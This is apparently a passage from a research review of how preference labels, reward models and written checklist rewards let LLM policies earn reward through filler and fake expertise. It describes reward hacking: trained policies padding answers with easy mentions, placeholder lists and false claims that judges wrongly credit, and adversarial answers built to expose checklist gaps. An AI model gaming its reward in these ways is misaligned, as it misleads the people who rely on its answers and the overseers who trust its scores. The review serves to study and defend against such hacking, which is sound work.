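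The direct choices contained information that the ratings lacked. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The table shows the accuracy of 70-billion-parameter reward models trained on different labels for these answers.

| Labels used in training | RewardBench average | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|
| All five ratings | 92.4% | 85.5% |
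| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0% | 84.2% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then pairs derived from ratings | 92.9% | 84.2% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then direct choices | 93.7% | 85.7% |

Using all five ratings did not raise average accuracy, even though the researchers tuned the weights for combining them on RewardBench itself. It did raise accuracy on hard chat questions by 1.3 points. The direct choices helped slightly more, but comparing them with derived pairs is a little unfair, because those pairs mostly repeated what the reward model had already learned from the ratings.

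Wang and colleagues ran a test on policies that avoids that problem. They trained one policy with DPO on the direct choices and another on pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings. The policy trained on direct choices had a length-adjusted win rate of 40.4%, against 32.6% for the other, and its answers were shorter, averaging 1,502 characters instead of 1,609. The shorter length is consistent with less filler, though nobody examined what the answers left out.

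The experiment supports using direct choices rather than rating scales, but it provides little evidence on whether separate criteria help. Every annotator rated the five qualities before choosing, so no group gave only an overall verdict.

The written guidelines were sensible about facts. Annotators had to put instruction-following first and correctness second, search the internet when unsure, and prefer an answer that admitted uncertainty if the question had no definite answer. The rules on length were much like HelpSteer3's, with the shorter answer winning a tie. But in one worked example, the winning explanation of photosynthesis was about twice as long as the losing one, and the sample justification listed its formatting and "additional facts" as strengths. Extra information also decided an example about renewable energy. The added facts may well be useful, but a labeller who copied these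 examples would learn to prefer answers with more information. The guidelines also ranked formatting above clarity, so labellers who followed them exactly could teach a reward model to favour lists.

The researchers used a language model to classify the annotators' justifications. Of these, 63.7% were about how informative the answers were, 16.0% about how truthful they were, and only 0.3% about how authoritative they sounded. Wang and colleagues take the rarity of such stylistic reasons as a sign that the guidelines kept attention on substance. I would give this less weight, because an annotator swayed by a confident tone will probably write that the answer is informative or correct. Training a model to write a justification before choosing also led to a lower score on RewardBench (88.1%) than training it only to name the better answer (90.0%).

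### More detailed instructions can lower the score

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, came closest to a controlled test of a rubric's wording, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the labeller. They had it judge answers to the same prompts under six sets of instructions, trained a smaller policy with DPO on each resulting set of pairs, and averaged each policy's scores on five benchmarks. The simplest instructions, which asked the labeller to score one answer at a time, did best at 43.45. A plain request to compare two answers gave 41.47. Adding general guidelines and a request for an explanation gave 41.23, and replacing those guidelines with detailed ones for each task lowered the score to 40.33.

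He and colleagues conclude that a detailed checklist narrows the judge's view, but the individual benchmarks suggest another possibility. Scores were lower with the detailed guidelines than with the general ones on MT-Bench, WildBench and ArenaHard, where another language model grades the answers. On Eurus and LiveBench, which mostly have checkable answers, one score barely changed and the other rose by 0.9 points. The detailed guidelines may therefore have produced worse labels, or labels that agreed less with the grading models' preferences. Those models often favour length and polish, so a rubric that successfully penalised filler might also lower scores on the three model-graded benchmarks. The study had no test for filler or fake expertise that could settle this.

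A language model also wrote the detailed guidelines, which is a risk. *C2* (2026) found that a reward model judged less accurately when it used criteria it had written itself. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), annotators with legal knowledge write the criteria for each question instead. A language model or a fixed rule scores the answers, and an annotator then checks each resulting pair against the criteria. The researchers keep only the pairs on which the annotator and the automatic score agree. This gives clean labels, but also discards any pair in which the language model's score wrongly favoured an answer because of its false authority and the annotator noticed.

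### Requiring labellers to check

Instructions to be accurate achieve little if labellers have no means of finding out what is true. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined written criteria with compulsory checking. They started from 40 million public preference pairs, most of which had labels from language models, and set out to correct or discard the bad ones. The first stage ran for eight rounds:

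1. Language models described each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer should contain, and a guideline for judging that particular pair.
2. Human annotators edited these descriptions and labelled some of the pairs. For factual claims they had to use a search engine, and for code they had to have a language model run it. They could consult language models on anything but could not leave the verdict to them.
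3. The researchers trained a reward model and tested it on the human-labelled pairs.
4. For every pair that the reward model got wrong, a program retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It retrieved fewer for pairs the model got right: four if the predicted probability was 0.6, and one if it was 0.95.
5. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt as a guide.

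A second stage applied the resulting reward models to the rest of the collection without any human labelling. It ended with 26 million pairs.

The researchers gave the same annotators three different sets of pairs with a similar mix of tasks. For the first set, annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. For the second, they also had the written descriptions and guidelines. For the third, they followed the full protocol with search engines and other tools. A reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0 reached 71.4 after training on the first set, 72.1 on the second and 74.2 on the third.

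The written criteria added 0.7 points and the tools another 2.1. Because the three sets contained different pairs, the researchers had first trained a reward model on each set without the new labels, and these models scored within 0.6 points of each other. The gain from the written criteria is barely larger than that difference. The gain from the tools is more convincing, but the tools included both search engines and advanced language models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of looking up a fact from that of asking another model's opinion.

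Liu and colleagues also relabelled their human-verified pairs by four methods and measured agreement with the verified labels.

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, plus similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

People helped by a language model scored 6 points higher than people without it on objective pairs but only 1 point higher on subjective ones, as expected if the model mainly helps them check facts and code. The verified labels came from annotators who had worked with these tools, which favours the methods that use them. The 93% may also be too high because the labelled examples came from the same verified collection. These figures measure agreement with a careful procedure, so if a false claim fooled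 annotators using a search engine, a label that accepted the claim would count as correct.

Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes to check. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, very roughly 100,000 in total, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each. They prioritised objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. The data might therefore be missing convincing fakes that a five-minute search could not expose.

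### Volume, curation and human input

More data alone might explain a better reward model, so the researchers compared several versions of the dataset as it grew over the eight rounds. The scores are averages over the benchmarks.

| Treatment of the labels | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, unchecked | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without people | 71.0 | 74.2 |
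| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, with wrong labels reversed instead of discarded | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million unchecked pairs did not raise the reward model's score above its starting level, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to overtake the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Filtering helped somewhat without human guidance and much more with it. Reversing the labels that both people and language models thought wrong added another 4 points, so many of the public labels were probably backwards. Without human guidance, reversing labels made almost no difference (74.5 instead of 74.2).

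The people who provided the "human input" could use written criteria, search engines and language models. Human judgement alone does not explain the 79.0, since annotators who saw only the answers had improved the reward model by just 0.4 points. The language models that did the unassisted filtering were also mostly from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

The most relevant result for filler and fake expertise comes from the hard part of RM-Bench, in which the wrong answer has the better style. The previous Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 49.3%, no better than guessing. Its successor, built on the same Llama model, scored 86.5%. The volume, variety and label quality of the data all changed between the two, so better instructions can explain only part of the gain. A successor with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on the same 26 million pairs, scored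 54.8%. Good labels evidently don't help much if the reward model is too small to learn the difference between a true answer and a polished false one.

Nor did the careful labels remove every weakness: the new 8-billion-parameter model is the one that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy caught favouring hallucinated content.

Liu and colleagues also mention an early experiment, for which they report no figures, in which they mixed pairs that followed opposite preferences. The reward models then tended to pick up features such as text format. Wu's scrambled labels had a similar effect on length. Two groups of labellers who apply different standards could therefore make the reward model rely on surface features that neither group cares about.

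### Whose standard the labels express

Labellers may apply different standards because nobody has told them whose standard to use. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for labellers. Under *extension*, they apply the developer's judgement to more cases than the developer has time for. Under *evidence*, they report something the developer doesn't already know, such as a fact about the world or what other people think. Under *authority*, they decide the matter on behalf of the public, and the developer has a reason to accept the result even when the developer disagrees with it.

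These roles need different rubric questions and different ways of handling disagreement. The questions below are examples, and the last column follows Coyne's analysis.

| Role | Question in the rubric | Treatment of labellers and their labels |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does this paragraph count as padding under our style guide? | Check labels against the developer's own; replace labellers who diverge |
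| Evidence about facts | Given what you know and have looked up, does salt melt ice by heating it? | Choose labellers for expertise; expect them to agree |
| Evidence about readers | Would most people who ask this find the equation useful? | Sample the readers; keep the percentages |
| Authority | Should the assistant take a side on this political question? | Choose a representative group; do not remove dissenters |

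The three roles conflict if a developer mixes them carelessly. OpenAI's InstructGPT project mostly used extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants for agreement with their own labels. But they also told labellers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without explaining whether to judge this by OpenAI's view, their own or the public's. Coyne argues that such instructions produce labels made on different bases, and that this may partly explain why labellers agree so little.

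Labellers' useful role in detecting fake expertise is to provide evidence about facts. Neither a developer's style guide nor a representative vote can make the halide cascade true. Coyne reasons that developers have no special advantage over labellers in judging facts such as a medicine's dosage, but neither do labellers chosen without regard to what they know. Combining labellers' verdicts makes sense only if each labeller is more likely to be right than wrong. If three independent labellers each recognise the better answer 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 35% of the time.

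Filler is partly a matter of taste, so a developer could reasonably label it by a house style or by asking readers. If one reader in five prefers the version with more jargon, a majority label discards that disagreement. Keeping the percentage lets the reward model learn a smaller gap between the two versions' scores.

Coyne recommends splitting "better" into separate qualities and running a suitable labelling process for each. This would be expensive, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts. The practical evidence is also limited. Coyne cites Ivison and colleagues for the advantage of separate ratings, but their controlled comparison found only the 0.7-point difference. The better argument is that checking a fact and judging a style need different people and different tools.

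### A vague criterion, rewritten

The following rewrite is an illustration, and nobody has tested it. Suppose a rubric says:

*Choose the answer that is more helpful and shows more knowledge of the subject.*

A hurried labeller could choose the falsely expert road-salt answer in good faith, because it sounds more knowledgeable than any other. A more useful version would tell the labeller what to do:

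1. List the statements that answer the question. Leave out any sentence that would fit almost any question or that the person asking would not miss.
2. Look up each remaining statement and mark it as supported, contradicted or not found. Open every cited source. If the answer gives no author, title or date, treat the source as not found.
3. An answer whose main statement is contradicted loses to one without that fault. Otherwise, prefer the answer whose supported statements better meet the needs of the person asking.
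4. Do not give credit for technical terms, confidence or length in themselves, and do not take credit away for them either.
5. If you cannot settle an important statement, send the pair to a specialist instead of guessing.

| Answer | What remains after step 1 | Result of step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | Salt lowers the freezing point; it fails in severe cold | Supported |
| Expert and correct | The same, with the cause and the size of the effect | Supported |
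| Padded | Nothing beyond a restatement of the question | Nothing to check |
| Falsely expert | Salt heats the ice; the literature has established this | Contradicted; source not found |

Both correct answers now beat both bad ones. The choice between the plain and the expert answer depends on who is asking, so the rubric doesn't lead labellers to punish real expertise. The padded answer beats the falsely expert one because step 3 ranks a false explanation below an empty one. The developer chose that ranking and another developer might reverse it, but the result of step 2 should be the same for everyone.

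Labellers could still misuse these steps by merely counting supported statements. This would reward answers full of true but irrelevant facts, which are another kind of filler. Step 1 is meant to prevent this, but it requires judgement that a search engine can't provide. Labelling would also take longer, so a developer with a fixed budget would get fewer pairs.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies had people label the same pairs under two rubrics and then compared how well the resulting reward models detected filler and fake expertise. Ivison et al. and He et al. kept the prompts the same but used language models as labellers and trained policies directly. Liu et al. used human labellers and trained reward models, but had them label different pairs under each set of instructions.

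A developer could run the experiment by randomly dividing one pool of labellers into four groups. Two groups would use the vague criterion and two the rewritten one. Under each criterion, one group would have to look up factual claims and the other would work from the text alone. This would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the checking, which the Skywork experiment could do only roughly. All four groups would label the same pairs of answers, including plain answers paired with falsely expert ones and short answers paired with padded ones. With 5,000 pairs and three labellers per pair in each group, the experiment would need 60,000 labels. At Skywork's estimated cost per label, these would cost between $6,000 and $42,000, though careful checking could cost more.

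The developer would then train reward models from the same starting point on each set of labels, repeating each run several times because differences in this field are often below one point. The test set should contain answers with faults that specialists have confirmed, and correct technical answers. If the two rubrics lead people to the same choice on nearly every pair, there is little point in training the reward models, because they will be nearly the same too.

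## Experiments in which a written checklist is the reward

With a checklist reward, a judge scores the policy's answers directly against written criteria, without a reward model. Filler and fake expertise can still earn reward if the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or if the checklist omits whatever is wrong with the answer.

### How mentioning more can beat explaining

Let w_k be the weight of criterion k, and let g_k be 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The reward that Mahmoud and colleagues used is

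R = [ Σ w_k · g_k (over positive weights) + Σ |w_k| · (1 − g_k) (over negative weights) ] / Σ |w_k|

This example uses an invented checklist for the road-salt question and two answers. The plain answer explains how salt melts ice and says that salt fails in severe cold. The padded answer mentions cold weather, sand, rust and careful driving, and ends with a summary, but it explains nothing.

| Criterion | Weight | Points, plain answer | Points, padded answer |
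|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that dissolved salt lowers the freezing point | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mentions that salt fails in severe cold | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Names another way to treat ice | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mentions damage to cars or plants | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reminds drivers to take care | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ends with a summary | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Claims that salt heats the ice | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reward | | 12/20 = 0.60 | 15/20 = 0.75 |

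The answer that doesn't address the question still scores higher, even though the judge got every verdict right, because the four easy mentions are worth 8 points together and the explanation is worth 5.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how real medical checklists score flawed answers before training any model. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it at all. A harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about one point, so the effects of these last two errors can't be distinguished from the effect of rewording.

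### When the judge is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues varied the judge and kept everything else the same, to separate the judge's errors from the checklist's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The checklists came from a public collection written by language models. In each subject, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers by the same criteria but did not affect training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

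Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge newly marked the policy as satisfying. They counted one of these judgments as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

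By the end of the runs with the weak judge, the panel considered most of the new credit undeserved. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong credits in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Results on HealthBench, an outside test from OpenAI, were consistent with the panel's. The test uses medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and stayed close to its best score.

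The researchers used a language model to sort, by cause, 53,447 cases in which the judge wrongly credited an answer with meeting a requirement. In 36% the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, and in 35% it inferred something the answer didn't state. In the other 29% it accepted a related concept or the same general topic in place of the exact claim. A vague paragraph on the right subject could gain credit through any of these errors. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, in nearly the same proportions.

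No person checked these credits, so "wrong" means only that three models rejected them. On a separate set of answers with verdicts from medical and science experts, the panel's unanimous rejections scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. The gap of roughly five points on ordinary answers grew much larger in training, presumably because the policy kept moving towards answers that its judge misjudged. A developer who tests a judge only on ordinary answers will underestimate the damage its errors do in training. The researchers trained each configuration once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

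The training score did not reveal the decline, since it was at or near its highest point when each run ended. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the policy's probabilities. They had the policy write answers with the checklist in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the checklist. In every run, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. A developer can measure the gap without paying for a panel.

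Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, found that judges usually still gave credit after the required content was deleted from an answer. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 remove everything needed to satisfy one criterion, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In a control, GPT-5.5 removed the generic statements and kept the required content, and the judges gave the credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The checklist requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

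### When the checklist is wrong

A better judge reduced the undeserved credit, but the answers still got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 prompts to compare the original model with the final policy from the medical run that used the strong judge. The panel models preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the checklist, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the checklist, on a scale from 1 to 7.

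| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Meanwhile the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. This is the filler problem in nearly pure form, with errors added.

The judges without the checklist had instructions to rate each quality, pay special attention to false claims, and score a long list with several mistakes lower than a short, accurate answer. Some of the reversal may come from this emphasis on accuracy, which made the standards for the two sets of verdicts different. Still, most patients would probably want answers that meet these criteria, which the training checklists barely covered.

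To find out what the checklists covered, the researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, held 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which penalise faults such as false statements or invented details, held 8.6%. Someone writing a checklist can list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble, which would explain the imbalance. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

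The link between this imbalance and the worse answers is correlational. Among answers to the same prompt, those that satisfied more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false was essentially uncorrelated with the number of presence criteria satisfied (−0.01). This suggests that these answers contained more false claims because they made more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be false.

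The trained policy's overall rating fell much less on HealthBench questions, by 0.24 points compared with 1.02. Absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's checklists, and the paper describes the smaller drop as consistent with that better balance. But those checklists weren't used in training and the judges didn't see them, so the questions themselves are a likelier explanation. A proper test would shift weight from presence to absence criteria and retrain the policy, which the study didn't do.

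### Who writes the criteria

Expert time is expensive, so developers often have language models write the checklists. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy this loses, using 1,147 difficult preference pairs selected from existing benchmarks. In many of them, the rejected answer is at least 50% longer than the chosen one, better formatted, or more confident and professional in tone. These resemble the toy model's split pairs, in which one answer has better substance and the other has better style. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged two independent drafts. Judges then picked the better answer with no criteria, with criteria they had written themselves, or with the human ones.

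| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human criteria than with their own. Sampling more model-written checklists didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when the researchers sampled 32 instead of four. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% with two human criteria to 85.3% with eight.

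The scores without criteria are low partly because of how the researchers selected the pairs. They looked for pairs with misleading surface features and kept some because judge models had reasoned badly about them. This selection may also make the human criteria look slightly more helpful than they are. But each row compares the same judge on the same pairs, and a gap of more than 20 points is too large to dismiss.

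One prompt shows how a poor checklist can reward fake expertise. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written criteria reward an answer that points out the missing rate and asks for it. The model-written criteria check only the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% and gives an exact figure scores higher.

Five methods of generating criteria recovered between 26% and 54% of the criteria that human annotators had written. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the annotators' criteria. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinated, which is too harsh, since a criterion can be sensible even if no annotator thought of it.

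A model may write better criteria if it sees a bad answer as well as a good one. *OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), shows a language model a prompt with the chosen and rejected answers from a preference pair and has it describe how they differ. The differences become hard rules for explicit requirements and principles for broader qualities. A filter then discards checklists that fail to reproduce the original label.

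With this method, the choice of rejected answers affects the checklist much as it affects a reward model. If the chosen road-salt answer is plain and correct and the rejected one is padded, the obvious criterion is that the answer should explain the mechanism. If the chosen answer is instead the expert one, "uses precise technical terms" separates the pair equally well, but an answer with fake expertise would also meet that criterion. If the plain answer is chosen over the falsely expert one, the criterion is more likely to be about the false claim. The filter doesn't protect against labellers who were fooled by fake expertise, because it keeps the criteria that match their mistaken labels.

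In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, criteria in the style of *OpenRubrics* did best among those written by models. They reached 58.1% with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, compared with 85.3% for human criteria with the same judge. But the judge had to write the *OpenRubrics*-style criteria from the prompt alone, so the result doesn't measure the benefit of seeing a rejected answer.

### Criteria that must hold together

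The padded road-salt answer earned points for easy mentions that made up for its missing explanation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tries to prevent this by grouping criteria and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the first two criteria in the road-salt table are grouped with the ban on the heating claim, that group is worth 12 points and the other four criteria form a second group worth 8. The plain answer completes the first group and still scores 0.60. The padded answer completes only the second, so its score drops from 0.75 to 0.40.

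If the criteria are independent, the expected gain from making one of them more likely to hold is proportional to

(group's share of the total weight) × (probability that all the other criteria in the group hold)

The policy therefore earns almost nothing for a stray mention in a group it otherwise fails. The paper's full method, ProRubric, has a language model sort 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels credit for the whole group.

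In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, based on criteria specific to each question. Appropriateness is based on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. One criterion is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. The figures for trained policies are averages of three runs.

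| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score from 1 to 10 for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion about appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
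| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Training on the weighted sum raised the score that developers usually report but cut appropriateness by more than half. The resulting policy wrote about 10,900 characters in response to "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while the ProRubric policy wrote 5,300 characters and met both.

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. A single overall score did just as well, so strict grouping doesn't seem essential. Both rewards avoid giving separate credit for each criterion. Shorter answers alone hardly helped, so length was more a symptom than the cause. Adjusting the weights, by tripling those of critical criteria and removing formatting and duplicate criteria, didn't help either. This is weak evidence against the idea that better weights would fix the imbalance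 Mahmoud and colleagues found, but only 2.6% of the criteria became penalties, so the experiment barely tested the effect of more absence criteria.

The extra criterion in the last two rows requires the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. It is the simplest change in the table for a developer worried about filler, and it didn't reduce coverage. It is less impressive because it closely resembles the physicians' criteria used in the test, and because the training judge applied it badly. A stronger model overruled 52% of a sample of that judge's "not met" verdicts on the untrained model's answers.

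Fine-tuning the model to imitate published example answers, without any reward, gave better appropriateness than every row of the table. The model scored 66.3 on appropriateness and 35.1 on coverage. Each example was the best of six answers by checklist score, and using a checklist once in this way did no harm here. The harm came from optimising against the checklist's weighted sum.

The quality measure was fairly independent of the reward, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers, a different model supplied the training reward, and physicians wrote the criteria. On a large set of physician verdicts, DeepSeek agreed with the physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65). DeepSeek also wrote ProRubric's groups, which could favour that method, but replacing them with groups written by another model lowered appropriateness by less than two points.

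It is unclear whether the repaired training improved the model. The ProRubric policy scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. Two judges compared answers without a checklist and disagreed. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model to the ProRubric policy in 80% of decided pairs, while DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 33%.

### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward for a shortcut unreliable. At each training step, the method hides a random share of the criteria, usually 30% to 50%, and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all the answers to a prompt on the same reduced checklist, so GRPO can still compare them.

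Suppose two answers each lead their group by 6 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of six criteria worth a point each. If each criterion has an even chance of being hidden at each training step, both leads average 3 points, but the first disappears in half of all steps and the second in one of 64. Training should then reinforce broadly better answers more steadily than answers that lead on a single criterion. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

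These experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the judge when training Qwen3 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, graded the answers every 20 steps. The tests were ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions with their own checklists, and the hard part of HealthBench. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Criteria hidden | Best score | Average, steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
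| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The best checkpoint of the ordinary ResearchQA run scored 67.5, ten points more than the late average with hidden criteria. But finding that checkpoint takes a stronger judge, and the one in this study cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

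Without hidden criteria, answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late answer to the science prompts reached the length limit. With half the criteria hidden, the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5% on ResearchQA. The gains were largest on criteria that asked for comparisons, limitations and other analysis. The method did not improve sourcing. On criteria that asked for citations, the stronger judge passed at most 0.5% of the final answers from any of the three 8B runs.

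Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because an answer may still earn reward from one copy when the other is hidden. If a requirement appears twice and each copy has an even chance of being hidden, both are hidden in only a quarter of steps. Hiding similar criteria together raises this to half, and improved results further at every model size. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers, did worse than no intervention (27.0 on HealthBench-Hard). It may concentrate the reward on criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

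The stronger judge comes from a different company than the training judge, and physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria. But the judge still graded by checklist, so padding that no criterion covers can go unpenalized. The comparison also used one run per condition.

### Attacking the checklist before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for weaknesses in a checklist before a policy can exploit them. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A second confirms that the defect is real. A third revises the checklist, and the revision is kept only if it lowers the bad answer's score and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

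In one example, the checklist for a question about the capital of France requires the answer to name Paris. The attacking answer names Paris but places it in Asia, so the repaired checklist also checks the geography. On one benchmark, the loop lengthened the average checklist only slightly, from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

The researchers tested the checklists on nine sets of preference pairs. Checklists written directly from the prompt picked the chosen answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for the repaired checklists. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on *OpenRubrics* data reached 68.0%, which is lower than the result for the directly written checklists, but a different and probably stronger model wrote those.

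Writing out the bad answer was important. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the checklist but had no deliberate defect. As with the searches for a reward model's errors, the method depends on the model that certifies the defect. That model can catch a simple factual error, such as placing Paris in Asia, but it may accept a technical-sounding one, such as the halide cascade.

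The researchers then trained three small policies with GRPO on checklists for 2,000 prompts. Policies trained on the repaired checklists came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. In one of the two exceptions, which involved the 7-billion-parameter policy, the strongest competitor won slightly more often on raw preference, by 40.0% to 39.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0. After an adjustment for length, the repaired checklists led by 33.6% to 31.9%, so some of the competitor's advantage evidently came from length. Yang and colleagues call these results indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking, which is fair, since they didn't measure false claims or padding in the trained policies.

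The preference labels come from existing benchmarks and are independent of the attack loop. The results for trained policies are less independent, because GPT-4.1 judged all of them and a smaller related model, GPT-4.1-mini, had applied the criteria in the preference tests. No people rated the answers.

### Revising the checklist as the policy learns

A checklist repaired before training can't anticipate everything that a policy will try. The method that Fan and Yoon propose revises the checklist during training, using the policy's own mistakes. It also addresses the judge's habit of crediting missing content. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1:

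credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Coverage measures whether the answer contains the required content, and support measures whether the available evidence backs it. An answer about road salt that mentions the right topic without explaining it should score low on coverage, and the halide cascade should score low on support. A factor for relevance, coherence and concision can then halve the total, so padding directly lowers the score. Another reward depends on whether a small reader model can answer factual questions from the policy's answer alone.

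At the end of each training stage, weight increases for groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, within limits that prevent a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. A language model also rewrites one ambiguous criterion at a time. The rewrite is kept only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel and preserves the original requirement.

The most independent result comes from PubMedQA, where the policy answers yes, no or maybe to questions about medical abstracts and the researchers compare its answers with expert labels.

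| Model | GRPO | Best other variant of GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

The paper's headline gains of 6.0 to 20.4 points are relative to the first column. The lead over other variants of the algorithm is only 0.2 to 1.8 points, with one training run for each. These labels are also weak evidence about filler, because the correct label was one of the training criteria.

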